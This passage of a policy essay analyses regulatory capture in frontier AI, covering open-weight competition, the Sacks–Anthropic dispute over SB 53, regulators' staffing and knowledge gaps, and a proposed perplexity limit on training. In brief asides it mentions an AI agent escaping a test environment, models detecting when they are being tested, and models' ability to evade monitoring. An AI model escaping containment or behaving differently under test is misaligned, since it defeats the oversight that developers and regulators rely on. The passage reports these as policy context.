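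The general estimates and the October cyber estimate come from *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. The August one comes from the UK AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The last two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Even by that measure, a leading lab has less than a year before anyone can download a model as good as its current one.

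Followers can also train their models with much less computing power. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, about the same capability score as xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July. It estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or 86 times as many. If renting a chip that performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour costs $2 an hour, the two training runs would cost about $8 million and $700 million. Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and neither sum includes staff, experiments or failed runs. But the gap is so large that matching last year's best model must be far cheaper than building this year's.

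The lead at the frontier changes often, but mostly among the same companies. On Epoch AI's index, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice between August 2025 and March 2026, though some of these leads were smaller than the margin of error. More importantly, two rich companies trading the lead is not the kind of entry that competes profits away.

The market for AI models several months old therefore looks like the expanding industry without a barrier to entry, while the market for the newest models looks more like the one with a barrier. That barrier is mostly the cost of computing, not a rule. Open-weight models don't remove it entirely, because somebody has to pay for the chips that run them. Anthropic, founded in 2021, shows that a newcomer can still become a leading company, but it needed enormous amounts of money to do so.

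This gives the leading labs little reason to lobby for favours that every developer would share, but a strong reason to lobby for anything that delays the labs behind them. Anthropic takes in about $5.4 billion a month, or $65 billion a year. Suppose a rule delayed a rival's equally good model by one month, preserving 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue for that month. The delay would be worth about $270 million. At Anthropic's revenue rate at the end of 2025, it would have been worth less than $40 million. Growth may attract more rivals, but it also makes each month of delay more valuable.

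If demand for AI stopped growing, the labs would be in the position of the declining industry. The cost of training a model is entirely sunk. A lab can recover some of the cost of a data centre while demand is strong by renting its chips to another lab, but the chips would lose much of their value if the whole industry shrank. Nobody would then build new data centres to share in a subsidy, so the existing companies would keep nearly all of it. A slow-growth AI economy would not necessarily put the labs in this position, since the AI industry could prosper while the rest of the economy barely changed.

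### When high profits stop attracting newcomers

The theory assumes that new firms go where profits are high. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) tested this using about 40 years of data on American industries. They measured an industry's prospects by Tobin's Q, the ratio of its firms' market value to the cost of replacing their assets. Until the late 1990s, if one industry's Q was one point higher than another's, growth in its number of firms over the next two years was on average about 0.4 standard deviations higher. After that, the difference fell to around zero.

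An ageing population can't easily explain why new firms stopped entering the most profitable industries, because even if fewer people start companies, those who do should still choose the most promising industries. Greater advantages of size don't seem to be the cause either. Gutiérrez and Philippon's estimate of returns to scale rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, and the industries where it rose were not the ones where entry stopped following profits. Gutiérrez and Philippon blame regulation and lobbying instead. Before 2000, large changes in regulation had no clear link with the profits of established firms, but after 2000 higher profits usually followed. Regulation also held back small firms more than large ones, especially in industries that lobbied a lot.

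A link between lobbying and weak small firms doesn't show that lobbying weakened them. To get closer to a cause, Gutiérrez and Philippon looked at lobbying that followed unexpected changes in how much spare cash established firms had. This lobbying, too, hurt small firms relative to large ones. The result matters for AI because a boom gives leading companies more spare cash. But these are averages across very different industries, and they do not show that any particular rule was captured. Other researchers using similar data concluded that regulation did not cause the general decline in new business. Gutiérrez and Philippon reply that such studies miss the effect because they combine small firms, which suffer, with large ones, which may not.

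Political connections are another way for established firms to protect themselves. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018) studied Italian firms from 1993 to 2014 and counted a firm as connected if it employed a serving local politician. About 4.5 percent of firms in the average industry were connected, but they accounted for 33.6 percent of employment. Among firms with more than 100 workers, 45 percent were connected. Relative to its size, the largest firm in a market typically employed the most politicians and, among firms with patents, produced the fewest patents. Akcigit and colleagues call this the "leadership paradox".

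After very close local elections, firms that employed politicians from the winning party grew much more in size, but not in productivity, than firms that employed politicians from the losing party. Luck largely decides who wins such elections, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar. This is good evidence that political connections help a firm expand without making it better at what it does.

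The evidence that political connections keep newcomers out is weaker. In a simple comparison, markets where the share of connected firms was ten percentage points higher had entry rates about five points lower. After Akcigit and colleagues allowed for differences between industries, regions and years, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Most of the original gap may therefore exist because some industries, such as utilities and banking, have both many connected firms and few newcomers.

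The leading AI labs don't currently fit the Italian pattern, since they are innovating very fast while also lobbying. But they could come to fit it if AI progress slowed, because a company that can no longer stay ahead by building better models has more reason to rely on political connections.

### How a privacy law helped the largest suppliers

Rules can help large companies that never asked for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited the sites repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a French user.

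One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and the market was 17 percent more concentrated. Websites had mostly kept the biggest suppliers and dropped smaller ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share. Across all suppliers, the drop in use and the rise in concentration had both disappeared by the end of the year. But in advertising, the area regulators criticised most, concentration rose by 25.3 percent and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year.

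The rebound is hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years, so the number of suppliers might have recovered anyway. Regulators also didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have stopped worrying about fines. If so, a strictly enforced law could have a longer effect. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares, not prices, so the study doesn't show whether the remaining suppliers charged more.

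Google and Facebook benefited mainly from their customers' choices. A website that feared a fine could drop a small supplier it knew little about and keep a famous one. The same could happen in AI even if the law exempted every small developer from testing. A hospital choosing between two models might pick the one a government office has tested, because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The exemption would then be a disadvantage. Governments could avoid this by letting small developers volunteer for the same tests at public expense.

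### The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture in AI is about rules that supposedly keep small companies out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (reported in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. One of the laws in question was California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

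Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei (2025) pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument is weaker than the one about the exemption, because a company could want many start-ups to build apps on its model and still want none to train competing models.

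The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated his charge of capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. For example, he said it wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than less advanced ones. By Kahn's account, Sacks then wrote that any AI regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would have to wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on.

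Others share Sacks's suspicion. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Some AI researchers also saw an attempt at capture when Anthropic complained to the US government that Alibaba had used answers from Anthropic's models to build competing tools. They suspected that Anthropic really wanted a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which many American businesses use.

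How much an exemption helps depends on what the rule costs. Suppose the $2 million audit from the earlier example were due every year:

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Covered with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | No |
| $50 million | 4% | No |
| $500 million | 0.4% | Yes |
| $65 billion | 0.003% | Yes |

With the exemption, the heaviest burden is 0.4 percent of revenue, which would hardly stop anyone from entering. Compliance would have to cost $25 million a year to consume 5 percent of the revenue of a developer that had just reached the threshold. Kahn accepts that large companies comply with rules more easily, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour laws.

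Start-ups dispute that thresholds protect them, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They have some reason to worry, because a legislature can lower a threshold later and customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A start-up that hopes to become large also has to plan for the rules it will face at that size.

Most of the large AI companies don't behave as if these rules would protect them. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, and reports suggested OpenAI had tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry was still pushing for federal preemption of state laws. If SB 53 were a valuable barrier against newcomers, OpenAI and Google should have wanted it as much as Anthropic did. Their behaviour better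 fits Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's point about losses, because companies that have already sunk billions into AI can't escape the cost of a new rule.

However, a company can gain from a rule that its large rivals oppose if the rule writes that company's existing practices into law. A former congressional staffer described this strategy to Wei and colleagues. An exemption for small developers would not prevent it, but the strategy would give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI and Google, not over start-ups, which is different from what Sacks alleged. The strategy would also be hard to tell apart from sincere belief, since a company that believes in a safety practice would adopt it early and want others to adopt it.

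On Carpenter and Moss's test, the case against Anthropic over SB 53 is weak. Nobody in this exchange shows that publishing safety frameworks makes the public worse off. The exemption for small developers is evidence that Anthropic didn't intend to exclude them, though the claim that Anthropic proposed it comes from the company itself. Amodei told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that Anthropic didn't want "even just" to be accused of stifling competition. That concern alone could lead a company to support an exemption, but small developers benefit from it whatever the motive.

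Open-weight models will be a harder case. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. If a government allowed the release only of models whose safeguards nobody could remove, it might in effect ban all powerful open-weight models. Such a rule could have a good safety reason, but it would also remove the competitors most likely to push down the leading labs' profits. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models and supports testing them as they get closer to the frontier.

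Lighter tests for models behind the frontier would keep entry easy but reduce safety. Kimi K2.5 scored about as high in January 2026 as Grok 4 had in July 2025. If regulators had required the strictest tests only for the best models of the day, Grok 4 would have faced them and Kimi K2.5 might not have, although the two were about equally capable. A fixed capability threshold would treat both models the same way. But as AI improved, more small developers would cross the threshold, and it would gradually become the entry barrier that the lighter tests were meant to prevent.

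## How regulators fall behind in knowledge and staff

A regulator setting a capability threshold for AI models has to know how capable each model is, and the people who know this best usually work for the company that trained it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty studied this kind of dependence after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), he argued that regulators can end up serving an industry because they can't do their job without its help, even if nobody bribes officials or promises them jobs.

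### Advice from the only people who know

In McCarty's model, an agency finds it hard to learn about a complex subject that the firms it regulates already understand. The agency can follow the firms' advice, which is biased toward what they want, or it can regulate without knowing what its rules will do. An honest official will choose whichever is likely to do less damage. Firms can therefore shift the rules in their favor, up to the point where the agency would do better to regulate without their advice.

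Suppose some AI models need 16 weeks of safety testing and others need 24, and the regulator can't tell which are which. If it requires 20 weeks for every model, it will always be wrong by 4 weeks. A lab knows how much testing its model needs but recommends less. If the regulator thinks the lab has taken off about 2 weeks, it should accept the recommendation, because requiring 20 weeks would be a bigger error. It can't add the missing weeks back because it doesn't know exactly how many the lab took off.

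| Subject | Weeks needed | Error if the regulator requires 20 | Most a lab can take off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19 or 21 | 1 week | 1 week |
| Complex | 16 or 24 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Very complex | 10 or 30 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

An agency's own experts reduce this influence. If they could narrow the range from 10–30 weeks to 16–24, the lab could cut only 4 weeks instead of 10. Independent researchers can help in the same way, and so can rival companies that contradict one another. The influence grows if the agency can hire only people who learned the subject inside the industry, since they may share its assumptions.

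A government can also choose rules that require less knowledge. After the crisis, some reformers wanted to break up large banks or separate investment banking from ordinary banking. An official can enforce such a rule without understanding every product a bank sells. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be similar. Such rules are crude and would stop some harmless activities, but they leave the industry less room to give slanted advice.

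This kind of influence is difficult to classify with Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires that the industry intended the result. A lab that deliberately recommends too little testing would meet that requirement. But if its engineers sincerely believe shorter tests are enough, the same weak rule would not count as capture.

### Why the best regulators leave in a boom

An agency could hire its own experts, but it has to compete for them with the companies it regulates. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models this competition in finance. In the model, workers have either high or low skill and can become bankers or regulators. Skill is equally useful in both jobs. The only difference the model assumes between the jobs is that people get some satisfaction from being a regulator, perhaps because they want to serve the public.

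In the model, this satisfaction makes it harder for the agency to attract good people, and "the job that people intrinsically enjoy more ends up with worse workers". The table uses invented numbers to show why. In it, a highly skilled person succeeds 90 percent of the time and a less skilled person 50 percent. Banks compete for staff until they pay each person's full expected value, and everyone would accept $30,000 less to work as a regulator.

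| | Normal year | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful banking project | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Banker's pay, high skill | $180,000 | $270,000 |
| Banker's pay, low skill | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Regulator's pay, high skill | $150,000 | $240,000 |
| Regulator's pay, low skill | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost per successful investigation, high skill | $167,000 | $267,000 |
| Cost per successful investigation, low skill | $140,000 | $240,000 |
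| Low-skilled regulators an $8.4 million budget can employ | 120 | 70 |

The $30,000 discount is a much larger share of the less skilled person's pay, so the agency gets better value by hiring that person. When the boom raises bankers' pay, the agency can employ only 70 regulators on the same budget, instead of 120. If it did have some highly skilled staff, they would be the hardest to keep, because their pay in banking has risen by $90,000, compared with $50,000 for less skilled staff.

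Bankers in the model misbehave when their gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a fine of $1 million and a 10 percent chance, a banker would break the rules for anything over $100,000. In a boom, fewer and less skilled regulators watch more bankers, so the chance of getting caught falls. If it fell to 5 percent, any gain over $50,000 would be enough.

Bond and Glode find that this allocation of workers is efficient in the limited sense that, given what employers can observe, no other arrangement would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Political limits on public pay may therefore not be why regulators are less skilled. But an outcome can be efficient in this sense and still be bad for the public, since a change that protected thousands of customers wouldn't count as an improvement if it cost one banker a bonus.

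### Where bank regulators go

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to trace the careers from 1988 to 2013 of about 34,000 people who had worked for an American bank regulator. The net flow of workers from the private sector into regulation was higher when the economy was weak, and its correlation with economic growth was −0.6.

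Before the financial crisis, the pattern arose much more because regulators left during good times than because bankers joined during bad ones. Using data up to 2006, Lucca and colleagues estimated that a recession cut the yearly rate of departures by about 1.35 percentage points but raised the rate of arrivals by only about 0.15 points. They also found that, after allowing for the national economy, the net flow into regulation was lower in states and years where banks were more profitable. This is good evidence that an industry's own growth can draw staff away from its regulators, whatever the state of the wider economy.

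The data support only part of Bond and Glode's theory, which predicts that the best regulators leave first in a boom. Regulators with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree did leave sooner than their colleagues, but booms did not increase their departures noticeably more than their colleagues'. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a degree is a rough measure of skill.

Agencies also found it increasingly hard to keep staff. About 88 percent of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. People who want a new job may be more likely to post their CVs online, so the true departure rates could be lower. Even in this sample, regulators moved to and from private jobs less than half as often as private-sector workers changed jobs.

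### Leniency or a show of skill

Officials who hope to work for a company might enforce the rules weakly against it, which is what critics of the revolving door usually worry about. They might instead enforce the rules strictly, because a company might prefer to hire someone who has shown skill by finding real violations. They could also make the rules needlessly complicated, because companies will pay for people who understand them.

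Lucca and colleagues found that more officials joined regulators, and more left for banks, in states and years with more of the harshest formal actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice. If officials earned bank jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left when enforcement was strict. Lucca and colleagues also cite a study by Agarwal and others that found more state regulators left for private jobs if they had given banks harsher ratings.

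Strict enforcement may make banks want more staff who know the rules, including officials who were never strict themselves. Data by state and year can't rule this out, and Lucca and colleagues call their own test somewhat naive. They also mention an older study of the Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later joined the industry voted in its favor more often in their last year. A commissioner's vote is worth far more to a company than a junior examiner's report, so the leniency theory could be right about senior officials even if it is wrong about most staff.

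Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, the firms became less risky and did more to manage their risks, especially if the new executive came from an agency that monitored such risks. On the day a firm announced a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to the industry. Investors might have expected either better management or political favours. The fall in risk is more consistent with better management, although a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire a former regulator to help.

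On balance, the data suggest that most officials advance by being competent and strict. Agencies' bigger problem is probably losing people they have trained. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Lucca and colleagues caution that limits on moves between regulators and banks could make it even harder to recruit and keep talented staff, which is a drawback of any cooling-off rule.

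### The money, staff and access of AI's overseers

The bodies that oversee frontier labs started with small budgets. The British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute that became CAISI. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in about $178 million a day, so it would earn the British sum in less than a day and the American one in under 90 minutes. These are early budgets, and revenue is not the same as spending on safety research, but it is hard to imagine a public agency's budget growing as fast as Anthropic's revenue has.

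Matching the labs' pay is even harder than these totals suggest, because a government can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Many of the labs' safety researchers also believe they are protecting the public, so, unlike most bank employees, they may find their work as satisfying as working for a government. If so, the agency in the banking example would lose its $30,000 discount. It would have no reason to prefer less skilled people, but its $8.4 million would employ only 84 of them in a normal year, or about 47 highly skilled ones.

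People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to lead research at the British institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American one, joined Anthropic in 2025. Moves like Irving's bring governments knowledge they would struggle to get otherwise, and neither move is evidence that anyone was lenient.

Access to the models matters as much as staff. CAISI and the British institute test models with the labs' consent, so an institute that publishes a damaging result may lose access to the next model. That gives it a reason to be tactful even if nobody there wants a job at a lab. The European Commission's legal powers remove much of this risk, but its officials still have to know what to ask for. A lab can truthfully answer every question about a finished model without mentioning a more capable one that it uses only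 internally.

Anthropic has offered outsiders more access than most laws require. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This could greatly narrow the gap in knowledge. But the plan is voluntary and Anthropic chose the measures, so regulators would still depend on the company for what they learn, and even more so if it also chose and paid the evaluators.

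### A limit that the labs would measure themselves

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits to their models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

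A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

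OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said that OpenAI had hurt its competitive position by pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

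Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that they leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models improve at tasks such as coding by getting feedback on their attempts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

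Kaplan's second objection was that the measure is easy to game. A lab could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan also expected a limit on pretraining to push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He suggested also tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

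Outsiders had found some of these problems before Kaplan replied. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) noted that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would predict ordinary text badly. They still thought a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety argument.

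Differences in how companies divide text into tokens can also mislead regulators. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one sixteenth. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. An official who didn't know this could write a rule that restrained Anthropic more than OpenAI while believing it treated them equally.

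A limit on perplexity might also slow AI less than it appears to. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, compared open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their general ability still rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading labs, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the finding would hold for those labs, particularly if a limit forced them to look for improvements elsewhere.

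This exchange was not capture, because no government has adopted the measure and there is decent evidence that OpenAI was sincere. As Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki had himself named several of the measure's weaknesses, including that it misses progress outside pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) also quotes him acknowledging that the published figures would help competitors.

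The exchange is also evidence against a strong version of McCarty's argument. Independent writers understood the measure well enough to criticise it within days, and a rival company supplied data that weakened OpenAI's case. A regulator who listened to all of them would have been much better informed than one who listened only to OpenAI. But the critics could discuss OpenAI's figures only because OpenAI had published them, and Ivanov had to use open-weight models. Rivals are also less likely to correct each other where they share an interest, such as on whether outsiders should be able to check their figures.

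### Whether AI can help regulators catch up

Regulators can use AI too, and it might replace some of the experts they can't afford. With tools like the one Tran and colleagues applied to public comments, an agency could compare a lab's safety report with its earlier ones, or write and run its own tests. It could download an open-weight model and do this without telling the lab what it was looking for.

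Better AI tools are most useful to a regulator that can compel labs to share information. In the testing example, a regulator that has all of a lab's results but too few people to analyse them could use AI to reduce its error from 4 weeks to 1. If the lab has kept the results secret, the error stays at 4 weeks, however good the regulator's AI is.

Labs have the same AI tools as regulators, and usually better ones, since a lab can use its newest model before anyone else has seen it. Suppose AI lets an agency read five times as many documents but lets the labs produce ten times as many. The agency would then read half as large a share of the labs' documents as it did before.

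Rapid progress may also make tests less reliable. In the proposal that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects that as models improve, today's main methods of checking their behaviour will work less well and models will more often detect that they are being tested. A regulator could then run thousands of automated tests and learn mostly how a model behaves when it detects a test. The labs would face the same problem. As AI does more of their research, their staff may understand their models less well, which would make their advice worse for regulators who rely on it.

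A government could test how much AI helps its officials by giving several teams the same lab report with errors deliberately added. Some teams would have AI tools, and some would have access to the underlying data. If the tools helped only the teams with the data, the government should spend any additional money on getting access to data rather than on software.

### Which kind of growth widens the gap

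Fast growth in AI capabilities widens the gap between regulators and labs by making the subject more complex. Officials who spend a year learning to evaluate one kind of model may find that the next kind needs different tests. AI tools offset some of this disadvantage, but probably not all of it while the labs have better tools and control much of the information.

Growth of the AI industry does more to draw staff away from regulators. If an agency's budget rises by 10 percent while the pay it has to match rises by 50 percent, it can employ 27 percent fewer people. Lucca and colleagues found that profitable local banks attracted regulators even after allowing for national conditions. This suggests that AI regulators could fall behind even in a slow-growing economy if the labs were thriving. Losing staff works against Peltzman's prediction, since a regulator who wants to be stricter in a boom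 may no longer have enough people.

Growth of the whole economy has a less certain effect. It gives officials other well-paid jobs to leave for, but it also brings in taxes that could pay for more officials. Governments wouldn't necessarily spend the money this way, and their budgets would still tend to lag behind the labs' pay unless a levy tied an agency's funding to the industry's revenue.

A slump in the AI industry would make it easier for regulators to hire, but governments would still have to want more staff. American bank regulators added many staff after 2007, when banks were in trouble. Lucca and colleagues think this was largely because Congress responded to the crisis with a law requiring closer supervision, and the agencies needed people to carry it out.

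## How dependence on AI investment makes governments lenient

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled bank regulation. By 2018, during a long boom, Congress was relaxing parts of it. Economists call regulation procyclical if it loosens in booms and tightens after crashes. Peltzman predicted the opposite, that regulators help an industry most when it is struggling. If AI regulation turns out to be procyclical, governments will be most lenient toward the labs while AI investment is booming, and this may happen even if the labs don't lobby for it.

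### Financial rules in booms and crashes

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, compares ten of the best-known financial booms and crashes, from Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crisis of the late 2000s. The 1720 bubble led Parliament to ban new joint-stock companies that lacked its explicit approval. Parliament repealed the ban in 1825, after intense lobbying and at the height of another bubble, and the crash that followed brought new reforms. In most of the modern cases, governments deregulated mainly in the five years before the crisis.

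Supervision often weakened as well. Japan's finance ministry, which oversaw the banks, lost staff during the boom of the 1980s. The American securities regulator's inflation-adjusted budget stopped growing during the dot-com boom and rose sharply after the crash. Regulators may lose staff in a boom because companies pay better, as Lucca and colleagues found, but these figures suggest that politicians also stop funding more staff. Staffing can be a misleading measure of supervision, though, as Ireland's central bank increased its spending on staff throughout the country's boom while the government openly promised "light-touch" regulation.

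Dagher found that senior politicians made the important decisions and agencies had little say. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) gives the example of Brooksley Born, who headed the American agency for futures trading in the late 1990s and wanted to regulate privately traded derivatives. The administration instead backed a law that kept the agency from regulating that market, and Born resigned. Politicians can overrule even an agency with excellent staff and no ties to industry.

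Sweden fits the pattern least. It lifted old restrictions on its banks before its crisis in the early 1990s, but supervision didn't weaken. Dagher attributes this to good governance and low corruption. One country is little evidence for that explanation, but Sweden's case suggests that a boom doesn't always weaken supervision.

The study's main weakness is that Dagher chose booms that ended in famous crashes. Governments may have loosened rules just as much, or not at all, in booms that ended quietly. The study also relies on the judgments of historians who knew how each boom ended. Dagher doesn't claim that the rules were too loose in the booms or too strict afterwards, so the study can't show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires an account of the public interest.

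### Why a boom makes rules look unnecessary

Dagher's simplest explanation is that politicians share the optimism of voters and investors. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a crisis that costs $50 billion. If a crisis seems 10 percent likely each year, the rule seems worth $5 billion a year and an honest government keeps it. If years of calm make a crisis seem only 1 percent likely, the rule seems worth $500 million a year and the same government drops it.

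Finance may not follow Peltzman's prediction because lax financial rules expose the public to a risk rather than a visible price, and that risk looks smallest in a boom. American surveys show that confidence in banks peaked near the height of the dot-com and housing booms. The risks of AI are also hard to see, so financial rules are a closer comparison than prices or tariffs. Barrage's study of aviation found that the regulator adopted slightly more safety advice after the industry had grown. Aviation could differ from finance because everyone hears about plane crashes and an independent board investigates them.

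Dagher also suggests that voters study financial rules only after a crisis, and that organised groups get the rules changed as voters' interest fades. That would be much closer to capture than shared optimism is, but both would produce the same cycle, so finding one in AI regulation would not show that the labs had captured anyone.

Almasi and colleagues add a reason why politicians might loosen rules more than public optimism justifies. In their model, the government limits the share of a bank's assets that can be risky. If K is the bank's own capital as a share of its assets and ζ is the fraction of their value that risky assets lose in a recession, the best limit is

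x* = K ÷ ζ

With this limit, losses in a recession use up the bank's capital but don't exceed it. If capital is 10 percent of assets and risky assets would lose 20 percent, the limit should be 50 percent. If they would lose 40 percent, it should be 25 percent.

Competent politicians in the model know the true loss, and incompetent ones guess from the same information as the public. If the public is optimistic and right, both kinds of politician would choose 50 percent, and voters couldn't tell them apart. A competent politician can stand out by allowing more, perhaps 60 percent. An incompetent one won't copy this, because the bank would lose 24 percent of its assets if risky assets lost 40 percent of their value.

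| Politician | Loss on risky assets | Limit chosen | Bank's loss in a recession | Loss beyond its capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, ignoring elections | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Competent, seeking re-election | 20% | 60% | 12% | 2% |
| Incompetent, sharing the public's false optimism | 40% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

After a crash, a competent politician sets the limit too low, below 25 percent, which blocks useful lending. In good times the politician sets it too high, and the error grows as the public becomes more optimistic. The model includes no lobbying or bribery.

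The model works only if politicians care about public welfare as well as re-election, and voters care about other issues besides competence. Otherwise, incompetent politicians would copy any limit, however dangerous. Almasi and colleagues built the model to explain a history they already knew, so its fit with that history is weak evidence for it. The model may also fit AI badly, because it assumes that some politicians know how large the risk is, and probably nobody knows this for frontier AI, including the labs.

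### Influence that comes from investment

Companies also have what political scientists call structural power, the influence that comes from a government's need for private investment. Charles Lindblom gave the best-known version of the argument in the 1970s. Voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation, but private companies decide how much to invest. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, even if no company has complained.

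Suppose companies plan to build $50 billion of data centres in a state, and an official thinks a new AI safety rule would lower the chance that they do so by 2 percentage points. The rule's expected cost is $1 billion in lost investment. If the plans grow to $500 billion, the expected cost is $10 billion. The official becomes more cautious although the rule and its safety benefits are the same, and lobbying records would show no evidence of this influence.

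Structural power is hard to fit into Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to act. Policy that results from structural power may be just as bad for the public as captured policy, even though the industry didn't act to bring it about. If a company threatens to cancel a project unless the state drops a rule, it does act, and the case starts to look like capture. But companies may not need to make such threats if officials are already worried about investment.

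A company has more leverage over a government before it builds than afterwards, because a finished data centre is largely a sunk cost and can't move. Fast growth keeps renewing this leverage, because a company that doubles its data centres every year always has more investment to withhold than one that has finished building.

However, a company can't escape every rule by moving a data centre. The EU's AI Act and California's safety law apply to developers that offer models in those places, wherever the chips are. A lab could escape these laws only by giving up customers, which would cost it much more than choosing another site. Structural power should therefore be stronger over taxes, electricity and building permits than over model testing.

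### How much American growth comes from AI

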